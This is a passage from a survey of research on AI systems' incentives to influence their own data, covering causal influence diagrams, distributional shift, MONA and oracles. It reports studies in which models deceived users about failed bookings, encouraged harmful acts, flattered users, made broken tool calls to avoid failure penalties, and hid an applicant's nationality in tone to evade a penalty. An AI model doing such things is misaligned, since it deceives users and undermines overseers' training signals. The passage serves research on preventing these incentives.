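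In the hiring example, a degree is good evidence of hard work if only hard-working people go to university, and no evidence if everybody does. The firm therefore needs to know the worker's rule for deciding whether to go to university in order to interpret the degree. If the firm could see who was hard-working, it would hire only those people, whatever the worker's rule was. The worker's rule would no longer be relevant to the firm's, but the firm's rule would still be relevant to the worker, because it determines whether a degree leads to a job.

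Hammond and colleagues use mechanised graphs to distinguish interventions made before agents choose their policies from those made after. Suppose the government sends every worker to university without informing the hiring system. If nobody went before, the system may have any rule for graduates, because no graduate ever applied. Workers' average payoff could be anywhere from −1.5, if the system rejects all graduates, to 3.5, if it hires them all.

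If the government announces the measure first, the system can adapt to the fact that a degree no longer provides information about the worker. Hiring everyone gives the firm an average of 0.5, compared with −0.5 for rejecting everyone, so the system hires everyone, and workers average 3.5. If the government instead announces a lottery that sends half of all workers to university, the system again hires everyone, and workers average 4.25 because fewer of them bear the cost of a degree.

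The self-driving car company in an earlier section confused these two kinds of intervention, because it tested single actions and then changed a policy that other drivers could learn about. A mechanised graph represents the drivers' response as an arrow from the cars' policy to the drivers' policies.

Kenton and colleagues' discovery procedure can miss an agent that benefits only by getting another agent to change its policy. In one of their examples, the first of two agents affects only the second's utility, while the second affects both utilities. The first agent could still benefit from a policy that leads the second to change its own, but the procedure labels the first agent's decision as a chance node. It assumes that agents don't influence each other's policies like this, and Kenton and colleagues leave open which learners would.

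Researchers have since extended the theory of causal games and connected it with other kinds of model. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) gives a sound and complete characterisation of the interventions possible in causal games. In *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (2025), Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani convert a causal model into a game that agents play in stages.

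Kerkhove and colleagues give the example of a car with a distracted driver and an assistance system that brakes for an obstacle. The car would have collided with the obstacle if the system hadn't braked, so the braking is a cause of the safe outcome. They prove that, under their definition of causation, a group's choices caused an outcome exactly when the group had a strategy to prevent it, provided everybody else acts as the causal model prescribes. This connects two ways of assigning responsibility, by who caused an outcome and by who could have prevented it.

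### Limits of the diagrams

To use a diagram, researchers must already know which variables affect which. Everitt and colleagues point out that this is easier than in many other uses of causal models, because engineers choose the system's inputs and objective. But engineers don't choose how people react. An engineer who assumed that posts don't affect opinions would leave out that arrow and wrongly conclude that the recommender had no incentive to change opinions.

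A graph with the right arrows can also be ambiguous. Kenton and colleagues found that one proposed redesign of the recommender's objective either removes the influence on opinions or leaves it in place, depending on how the engineers obtain their model of clicks. The diagram is the same in both cases. They conclude that the path criterion is reliable only if the mechanisms of all chance and utility nodes are independent of other mechanisms. A click predictor trained on past users breaks this condition because how people react to posts determines what it learns.

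The graph also doesn't show how large each incentive is. In the example with the table of clicks, the change in opinions was worth 18 clicks per user, but the diagram would be the same if it were worth a hundredth of a click. A designer who finds incentives on ten variables therefore can't tell from the graph which matter most.

Relationships that change over time are awkward to represent. A diagram can have separate nodes for a user's opinions in January and February, but its arrows are fixed in advance. If some users get tired of the feed in March and start choosing their own posts, their opinions begin to determine what they see, and the diagram needs a new arrow. An engineer could draw every arrow that might ever be needed, but then the criterion would indicate possible incentives almost everywhere.

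The results so far are most complete for a single decision, but the choice of a whole policy can count as one decision. Researchers can also fix the agent's later policies and analyse one action at a time. *MONA* (2025) does this for an ordinary reinforcement learner and finds possible control incentives on every later state and reward, because each state affects the next.

When the decisions depend on each other, fixing all but one can hide part of the problem. Suppose two parts of a program must pick the same code word and neither can see the other's choice. The best rule for each depends on the other's rule, so they can't be optimised one by one in any order. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (2024) addresses *value of information* in problems of this kind, which is whether an agent would benefit from seeing a variable before it decides.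 As the paper's title indicates, even this simpler question had no complete answer at the time.

Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, extend structural causal influence models to decisions that recur. They divide a long problem into parts connected by "bridge" variables, which carry everything in one part that affects the next. For a person deciding how much to spend this year and next, the bridge may be just the person's savings. If spending a lot this year also makes the same amount less satisfying next year, the bridge must also include this year's spending. For the recommender, the bridge would have to include users' opinions, because today's posts influence those opinions, which in turn affect next month's clicks.

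A good bridge makes the problem much easier to solve. If each of two parts has 1,000 possible policies, a naive search compares a million combinations. With a bridge that takes only ten values, a program can find the best policy in the second part for each value, which takes 10,000 checks, and then compare the 1,000 policies in the first part. Benthall and Lujan's models, which so far cover only one agent, can also limit what the agent may do and specify how it forms memories, whereas standard models of decisions with hidden states assume that it forms its beliefs rationally.

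Researchers still use the diagrams in theoretical work on AI. For example, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to define the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) reviews models that combine causality with game theory and finds that their practical applications remain limited, partly because researchers find them hard to understand and implement.

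## Learners that improve their scores by changing their data

A causal influence diagram can show that a recommender might gain by changing its users' opinions, but not whether a particular learner will end up doing so. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this question with very simple learners in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They introduced the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for changes that a learner causes in the distribution of its own data.

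Some programs are meant to change the data they learn from. A good collision alarm makes drivers brake, so the crashes it warns of don't happen. Such a change is a problem when it raises the program's score in a way the engineers didn't intend. Suppose they judge a news recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks. Recommending inflammatory articles may drive moderate readers away or change what the remaining readers like to click on. If this makes clicks easier to predict, the recommender's score rises even if it has learned nothing more about its original readers.

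### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's score. The incentive is *revealed* if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than by chance, and *hidden* if the learner wouldn't. It is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way.

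In the news example, an incentive to drive readers away is present if some readers are harder to predict than others. If the engineers train the recommender on one click at a time, training doesn't reward it for having an easier audience next month, so the incentive is probably hidden. If they instead run many recommenders for a month and copy the most accurate, the incentive may be revealed, because a recommender's accuracy depends partly on which readers it has kept. The recommenders may still not act on it, for instance because it is too hard to learn which articles drive people away.

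A hidden incentive may do no harm for years, and then a new training method reveals it, although nobody has changed the objective.

### Two tests

Krueger and colleagues built two tests in which a learner can raise its score by changing its future data. It passes if it doesn't.

In the first example, the learner predicts two random numbers at every step, and its loss is the sum of the squared errors. Both numbers average 0, so the best predictions are 0 and 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Predicting 0 and 0 gives an average loss of 1 + 1 = 2 per step. Always predicting 0 and slightly more than 0.5 gives an average loss of about 0 + 1.25 = 1.25 per step after the first step, which is more than a third lower, even though the second prediction is worse.

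The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns ½ more in the current round, but it reduces the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −½. The researchers set the agent's discount factor to zero, so it should care only about the current reward and therefore defect. Cooperation stands for any action that gives up some reward now to make future data more favourable.

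Ordinary training passed both tests almost every time, but *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel, often failed them. Every T steps, this method replaces the worst-performing 20% of learners with copies of the best-performing 20% and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Failures were more common with short intervals, which allow more rounds of selection, and with large populations, which are more likely to include a few unusually cooperative learners.

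### Why the learners cooperated

One cause is that selection works over a longer period than the learners' own training. In the experiment, selection compared the learners' rewards on the last step of each interval. With an interval of ten steps, a learner that cooperates on step 9 gets 1 more reward on step 10, so selection favours it even though its own training ignores the future. To check this explanation, the researchers replaced the selection procedure with one that maximised the total reward over T steps. Learners cooperated only when T was greater than 1.

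*Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses these results and gives a deliberately unrealistic example of the same problem. Developers have 1,000 agents play 100 games of StarCraft each and keep the agent that does best in the final game. If agents could do anything in the earlier games to make the final game easier, this procedure would favour those that did.

A longer period can't be the only cause, because population-based training also produced cooperation when T was 1. The other cause is the correlation between an agent's present action and its previous one. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a step ago, so its reward tends to be 0, while a learner that habitually defects tends to get −½. Suppose one learner in a population of five cooperators starts to defect. It earns ½ at first, and selection copies it over another learner. Within two more steps both defectors are earning −½, less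 than the cooperators, and selection begins to replace them.

This correlation can mislead a single agent too. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, which here estimates an action's value as the average reward the agent received for taking it. The agent chose the action with the higher estimate, apart from occasional random choices. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −½ for cooperating, and the agent would defect. But the agent usually repeats its last action, so many of its defections follow a defection, and most of its cooperative choices follow cooperation. The two estimates can therefore stay nearly equal. When the estimate for defecting is higher, the agent defects, earns ½ the first time and −½ each time after that, and soon goes back to cooperating.

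In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. In a larger set of 30 runs that included those five, ten agents mostly cooperated. The researchers had started each agent with an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and set its previous action to cooperation. Without this setup, the agents always learned to defect. The result shows that a learner with a discount factor of zero can fail the test, but not that such failures are common. Training for immediate reward, a remedy discussed in the next section, may not work as intended if another part of the training procedure takes later results into account.

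### A simulated recommender

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Its recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks. At each step a reader arrives, the recommender picks an article for the top position, and the reader clicks on something. Readers of that type then become more interested in the top article's topic, and more or less likely to return, depending on how much the article interests them.

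The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, with and without population-based training, which selected for accuracy every ten steps. With selection, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but the mix of readers and their interests also shifted faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a site typically had only one type of reader left.

Some shift was inevitable because the researchers built it into the simulation, so the evidence comes from comparing the two methods. Selection led to less shift than ordinary training when accuracy was low, and to more only when accuracy was above 60%. This suggests that a learner must predict clicks fairly well before selection can favour useful shifts. However, accuracy is an imperfect measure of this ability, because a more uniform audience is easier to predict. The results also depended on the simulation's settings.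 The site had to start with a fairly even mix of readers, and the mix had to change faster than the readers' interests.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) simulated a Q-learning recommender whose objective, long-term engagement, gave it a clear incentive to change its users. The recommender consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, so that later ones matching their new views would succeed more often.

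### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*. It runs one copy of the environment per learner and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that cooperates still gives up ½, but the benefit of 1 goes to whichever learner arrives next. If there are more learners than steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to a copy before the next round, so none can gain from its own cooperation.

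Context swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests, and no Q-learning agent still cooperated most of the time. It was less reliable with small populations and short intervals. With ten learners and selection after every step, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

In the recommender simulation, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift caused by population-based training. Without population-based training, context swapping mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable here because the copies of the environment diverge. If one site has mostly sports fans and another mostly politics fans, a recommender that has adapted to the first is poorly prepared for the second.

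### Language models trained on user feedback

Companies now train some language models on their users' reactions, so a model can raise its score by influencing the people who rate it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this by repeatedly retraining a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on conversations that simulated users had rated. When a booking tool failed, these users gave the assistant poor ratings for admitting it, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

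In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from hints about their character. It encouraged those users and gave the rest appropriate advice.

The model was mostly exploiting ratings that these users were already inclined to give. A third setting came closer to auto-induced distributional shift. In it, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and those who tried it enjoyed it and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the risks, which led more users to try it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic.

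The researchers also tried using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking assistant then stopped lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of making them.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Users had liked it in small trials, and OpenAI released it although some expert testers felt something was off. The company began to withdraw it three days later. The update combined several changes, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed to the change in behaviour.

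*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta of a chatbot rewarded for replies that were likely to receive a heart emoji. With the strongest reward, users gave 28% more hearts, but the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so a farewell is a good predictor of hearts, and the model learned to say goodbye to people who hadn't finished.

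The company Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the engineers at first discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a file reader. Composer learned to make broken requests on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose it solves a hard task 20% of the time, scoring 1 for success and −1 for failure. A real attempt then scores −0.6 on average, while a broken request carries no penalty and keeps the failure out of the training data. The engineers then counted broken requests as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written.

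### How strongly people reward agreement

The evidence that people generally reward flattery is mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human choices between chatbot replies. The preferred reply was more often the more agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and ties were the most common result. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right.

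In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) flagged conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions. The flagged conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, which suggests that developers can't use ratings to detect harm that users haven't noticed. But the researchers couldn't see how the same users would have rated a different reply.

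Even a weak preference can have a large effect after training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines how a bias in people's comparisons becomes a bias in the learned reward, which training then amplifies. In a common form of this training, a penalty of weight β discourages the model from departing from its original behaviour. If one reply has a reward Δr higher than another, the ideal result is

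$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times e^{\Delta r/\beta}$$

Suppose people choose the flattering reply 55% of the time. A standard reward model then scores it higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. With β = 0.1, a model that used to flatter half the time would now flatter 88% of the time. But amplification isn't inevitable. When Sharma and colleagues repeatedly picked the best of up to 32 replies according to a standard Anthropic reward model, the share of potentially disempowering replies hardly changed.

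### Steering and side effects

A learner can also change its data without gaining anything from the change. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) started with a model that refused or safely answered 20 harmful requests. A simulated user commented on its replies and praised its refusals. The researchers then trained the model by on-policy self-distillation, described earlier, with a copy that had seen these comments, and repeated the process with each updated model. On a separate test, the model's compliance with harmful requests rose from 31% to as much as 55%, even though nothing in the procedure rewarded compliance.

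*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formally distinguishes influencing a person's preferences from having an incentive to influence them. A system influences preferences if they develop differently than they would have had the system done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if *every* optimal policy influences them. This definition still counts some side effects as incentivized. For example, a chess tutor's score might depend only on how well pupils play, but perhaps every optimal tutor would also make them fonder of chess.

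A stricter test is to remove the gain a learner gets from influencing its data, train it again and see whether the behaviour remains. Context swapping does this in the prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation then largely disappears, so the gain must have sustained it. Many studies lack such a comparison. In the simulations in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), training models to win over customers raised sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. These figures alone are not enough to tell whether the deception produced the extra sales or merely accompanied a more persuasive style.

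Steering in this sense doesn't require a plan. In the prisoner's dilemma, each policy that population-based training selected was a single number, the probability of defecting, so it could not have represented the future. Selection kept the policies that happened to cooperate.

Language models might be able to plan, but it is hard to tell whether they do. Williams and colleagues asked their trained therapy chatbot to write out its reasoning before it answered. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it often showed a willingness to deceive users for their supposed benefit. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it arrives at its answer, so this doesn't show whether the chatbot planned to manipulate anyone.

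## Ways to remove the gain from influence

Engineers can try to ensure that a learner gains nothing by influencing its data, whether or not it plans to do so. This removes its incentive to influence people, but it may still influence them as a side effect. Engineers who use the methods below therefore also have to consider how much harm the remaining influence could do.

### Scoring a recommender as if opinions had not moved

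In the recommender's causal influence diagram, the incentive to change opinions comes from the path posts shown → later opinions → clicks. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a *path-specific objective*, which leaves this path out of the score and keeps the direct path from posts to clicks. The designers choose a default action ā, such as showing neutral posts. They then score every action a by the clicks it would get if the user's opinions Z had developed as they would have under the default:

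$$\text{score}(a)=E\big[U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\big]$$

In the earlier example, partisan posts beat neutral ones by 38 clicks to 30 only because they polarised 60% of moderate users. If opinions had not changed, partisan posts would have earned 20 clicks, so the new score favours neutral posts by 30 to 20. For a user who is already polarised and would stay that way, partisan posts score 50 and neutral ones 25, so the recommender shows partisan posts. The recommender still responds to users' existing opinions, but it no longer gains by changing them.

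Suppose that moderate users would click on 35 of the partisan posts instead of 20. Partisan posts then score higher, 35 to 30, so the recommender shows them, and they still polarise 60% of the moderate users who see them. Most of these users end up polarised even though the recommender has no incentive to polarise anyone.

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the environment *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and deliberate influence on it could easily do harm. Their method is safe only if that part is also *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to be bad. They compare such a part to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but not from fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, but they know of no general way to prove stability.

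To compute the score, designers must know what opinions each user would have had after the default posts, and how the user, with those opinions, would have reacted to the posts actually shown. No experiment can show both for the same user, because nobody can read only neutral posts and only partisan posts in the same month, so designers need assumptions or a good simulator. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three approximations: simulating opinions under a policy the designers trust, applying a rule for how opinions usually change, or freezing opinions at their starting values.

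The result also depends on the choice of default. If the designers chose partisan posts as the default, 60% of moderate users would count as polarised whatever the recommender did. Neutral posts would score 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 25 = 27 and partisan posts 38, so the recommender would go back to showing partisan posts.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, treating readers' interests as delicate. Over 100 runs, all three approximations slowed the change in interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy. But interests kept shifting. They shifted somewhat even when the site picked articles at random, because the simulation makes readers more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender shows a reader the same topic more often, which adds to the shift even if the recommender has no incentive to cause it.

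### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

A path-specific objective requires designers to list the delicate parts of the environment in advance. *MONA* proposes a method that needs no such list. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". In state s, training favours the action a with the highest value of

$$r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a)$$

where the first term is the immediate reward and the second is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to take steps that pay off much later, provided that the overseer can see why they are useful.

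The paper proves that such an agent has a control incentive on the state and rewards of the current step but not on any later state or reward, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner has one on both current and later ones. This follows from the path criterion. Later rewards are not part of the utility for the current action, so no path leads from the action through a later state to the utility. The overseer's approval is still part of that utility, so the agent can gain by making an action look better than it is.

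In the main experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It received up to 1 point for writing valid and correct tests and up to 1 point for the share of them that its code passed. Suppose that trivial and thorough tests both score 0.9, and that the code passes all the trivial tests but only half of the thorough ones. The total is then 1.9 with trivial tests and 1.4 with thorough ones. Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with the total, so it favours trivial tests. MONA credits that step with 0.9 in both cases, so training gives the model no incentive to make its tests easy.

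The researchers ran each method ten times. Ordinary training produced tests that were correct but too simple, such as sets in which every test had the same answer. The model's recorded rewards were high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, recorded rewards were lower and the code did better on the held-back tests. The starting point was artificial because the researchers had told the model it was a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

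In a second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With both ordinary training and MONA, the model soon avoided almost all penalties for mentioning nationality (less than 0.002 out of 1). But after ordinary training, its decisions were better than was possible without knowing the nationality, because the model had learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, the summary praised a low ratio of debt to income, but for an otherwise identical English applicant, it warned that the margin needed "careful consideration". With MONA, the model scored about as well as was possible without knowing the nationality,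 and changing the nationality on an application made no difference to its score.

The benefit disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. A frozen copy of the model made the loan decision from each summary, and that decision served as the approval. The model went back to conveying nationality through tone, because this affected the copy's decisions. A short horizon protects against such strategies only if later results don't affect training some other way, as they did in population-based training.

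MONA also can't prevent cheating within one step, such as code that lists the expected answers. And it rules out good strategies that no overseer would approve in advance. In 2016, for example, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. For this reason, *MONA* recommends the method for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate, and advises developers of systems like those of 2025 to rely on better monitoring first.

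### Answers that nobody reads

An AI *oracle* is a system that only answers questions. It can still influence the world through its answers, and may gain by doing so if its reward depends on whether they come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a *counterfactual oracle*, which can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer.

Suppose investors ask an oracle to forecast a company's profit, and a random device withholds 1% of its answers. When it withholds one, an automatic system waits for the real figure and scores the answer. The other 99% of answers go to the investors and earn nothing. If F is the profit, o the oracle's answer and S the score, the expected reward is

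$$0.01\times E[S(F,o)\mid\text{unread}]+0.99\times 0$$

An answer written to sway investors can't raise either term, because the first covers only answers that nobody sees and the second is always zero. The oracle does best by forecasting the profit the company would make if nobody read the forecast. The 1% scales the reward but doesn't change which answer is best.

If one answer in 100 goes unread, ten thousand questions yield only 100 scored answers to learn from, and the investors go without an answer 100 times. This may differ less from normal practice than it seems, since engineers often keep gathering training data after deployment, as Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* points out. But the system must be able to measure an outcome for every unread answer. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work, somebody has to give the treatment in the unread cases as well.

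Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been, plus 60% of the forecast. For example, if a company would have earned 6 and the network forecast 6, it earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on those that people read. By the same formula, even a perfect counterfactual oracle would underestimate profits by 3.75 on average when people read its forecasts.

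For some questions, people need a forecast of what would happen if nobody read the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks wants a warning that helps prevent what it predicts. The oracle it designs never withholds an answer from real users, because the cases where nobody reads the answer exist only in the oracle's planning model. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone who reads such a forecast is no longer in the world it describes.

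The difference between the read and unread cases can be dangerous. Suppose engineers inspect a dam whenever the oracle's answer is missing, and the inspection cuts the risk of failure from 10% to 1%. The oracle correctly forecasts a 1% risk for the unread case. The engineers read this, skip the inspection and face a 10% risk.

A second oracle causes a similar problem. If people respond to a missing answer by asking another oracle, the first oracle's best answer is the one that would be right if they acted on what the second one tells them. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore warn against asking again. If two oracles each go unread 1% of the time, independently, both go unread only once in 10,000 times.

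### Why scoring for accuracy does not ensure honesty

A *proper scoring rule* is a formula for paying forecasters under which they expect to earn most by reporting what they believe. Under squared error, for example, a forecaster who gives probability p to an event loses (1 − p)² if it happens and p² if it doesn't. Honest reporting is guaranteed to be the best strategy only if the report doesn't affect the event. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that when it does, such rules can reward forecasters for manipulating the world, and constructed a class of rules that avoids this in a model with audits.

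Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers react to the forecast p, so that the chance of a run becomes

$$f(p)=p-\tfrac32\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be exactly right. But none of them gives the lowest expected squared error:

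| Forecast | Actual chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The forecaster does best by announcing that a run is certain. This overstates the risk by 5.4 percentage points, but it also makes the outcome easier to predict. Readers would have been much better off with the accurate forecast of 10%.

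A short calculation shows how general the problem is. The expected squared error is p² − 2p f(p) + f(p). At the best forecast between 0 and 1 its slope is zero, which gives

$$p-f(p)=f'(p)\,\big(p-\tfrac12\big)$$

The left side is the error in the forecast. It is zero only if the forecast is exactly ½ or a small change in the forecast wouldn't affect the outcome. If raising a forecast of 90% by one point raised the true chance by 0.2 points, the forecaster would overstate the chance by 8 points.

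Changing the scoring rule doesn't help much. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule rewards a dishonest report in some situations, even where the world dampens the effect of forecasts and only one forecast would come true. With two possible outcomes and a known limit on the forecaster's influence, a specially designed rule can make the errors arbitrarily small. But the stakes then vary enormously, so a human forecaster might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near ⅔ and a few cents for accuracy near ½. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the errors arbitrarily small. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the distance between the best report and the true probabilities averaged 0.10 under a quadratic rule.

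Training does produce honest reports if it holds the outcome's probability fixed while adjusting the forecast, as in the retraining described earlier. In the bank example, a forecaster that started at 50% would move down to 10%, and one that started at 70% would move up to 90%. Neither would be choosing an outcome to improve its score, but how likely a run is would still depend on the starting forecast.

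### Forecasts that depend on the response

Sometimes no single forecast can be right, as in the earlier example of drivers who avoid a predicted jam. Suppose social distancing always prevents an epidemic that would otherwise happen, and officials order it if the forecast chance of an epidemic exceeds ½. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses this example to argue for forecasts that give a probability for each response, such as "100% without distancing, 0% with it." The officials then order distancing, the epidemic doesn't happen, and both parts of the forecast are correct.

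This works because the forecast affects the epidemic only through the officials' decision. If A is the decision, Y the outcome and F the forecast, the condition is

$$P(Y\mid A,do(F))=P(Y\mid A)$$

Boeken and colleagues prove that a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist if A separates F from Y in the causal graph, and that otherwise the graph alone cannot guarantee one. A may fail to separate them if, for example, citizens read the forecast and stay at home whatever the officials decide. The forecast would then have to specify the citizens' behaviour as well.

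The decision and the outcome may also share a hidden cause. Suppose the officials see confidential hospital reports as well as the forecast. If they order distancing after a reassuring forecast, the reports were probably bad, but if they order it after an alarming one, the reports may have been fine. The chance of an epidemic given distancing therefore still depends on the forecast.

Even where correct conditional forecasts exist, a proper scoring rule may not reward them. Suppose one treatment works for 50% of patients and another for 25%, and a doctor always uses the one with the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the doctor uses the better treatment, and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster instead puts the better treatment at 20%, the doctor uses the worse one, so the false forecast is never tested. The expected error also falls to 0.19, because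 the worse treatment usually fails and its outcome is easier to predict.

Boeken and colleagues offer two remedies. One is to pay the forecaster according to how well the patients do, so that an honest forecast earns more than a false one. But this gives the forecaster a stake in the outcome instead of removing it. The other is to estimate from repeated cases how unpredictable the outcome was and subtract this from the error. An accurate forecast then has an expected error of zero whichever treatment the doctor uses, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering the doctor towards the more predictable one. The false 20% also adds no expected error unless the doctor sometimes uses the other treatment.

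### Training without feedback from consequences

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to the whole training process. It describes a predictor that learns to approximate the probabilities a Bayesian reasoner would reach from a fixed set of data. Its training must be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that nothing in it may reward, penalise, rank or select a version of the predictor because of what happens, or is likely to happen, when people use its answers.

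This rules out some kinds of selection as well as rewards. Developers cannot release two versions and keep the one whose forecasts came true more often, since that version may have been better at making them come true. Population-based training on results after release would break the rule for the same reason. Developers are allowed to record what happened and add it to the data for a later training run, so the predictor's influence can still reach the data its successors learn from.

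The predictor may forecast the effects of its own answers. It treats each answer as an intervention, which avoids the self-delusions described earlier. In the bank example, the developers could ask it how likely a run would be if they announced 100%, and it should answer 94.6%. It gains nothing if they then announce 100%.

Separate program code, which Bengio and colleagues call the Scaffold, decides which answers to release. Before it releases one, it asks the predictor how much this would increase the risk of some specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. A predictor counts as dangerous if the risk would still be too high with this check in place, for instance because it kept underestimating the harm. The central theorem limits the probability that training produces such a predictor:

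$$P(\text{dangerous})\le C\times R$$

If randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they do on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, which random predictors rarely make, and that C is small because training has no signal that favours dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if they shared a feature that it rewards, and the theorem assumes that this effect is limited. These are arguments about a design, and nobody has measured C or R in a working system. The safety case also assumes that nobody chose the data or the prior beliefs to steer the predictor's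 users.

The bound measures danger by the probabilities the Bayesian reasoner would assign, so it doesn't cover hazards that don't show up in the data. It also leaves out honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, questions designed to trick the system, agents built on top of the predictor, and several predictors that affect one another.

### When several answers would come true

Consequence-invariant training doesn't determine which forecast to announce when more than one would prove correct. In the bank example, the predictor would show that a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would prove correct if announced, and the Scaffold would have to pick one. Bengio and colleagues want the Scaffold to follow written criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest predicted risk of harm. If no forecast would prove exactly correct, the Scaffold may announce one that comes close.

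A preference for 10% seems reasonable when the alternative is a bank run, but in other cases the right criterion is less clear. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks an oracle for the chance that her startup will succeed. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true if announced, because investors and staff respond to the number. The oracle therefore helps decide the startup's future by choosing which forecast to announce, and a capable system might learn to use that choice for its own ends.

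Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities by a fixed rule. Let f(C) be the chance of success if the oracle announces the set C. The oracle reports the smallest set for which

$$C=\{f(C'):C'\subseteq C\}$$
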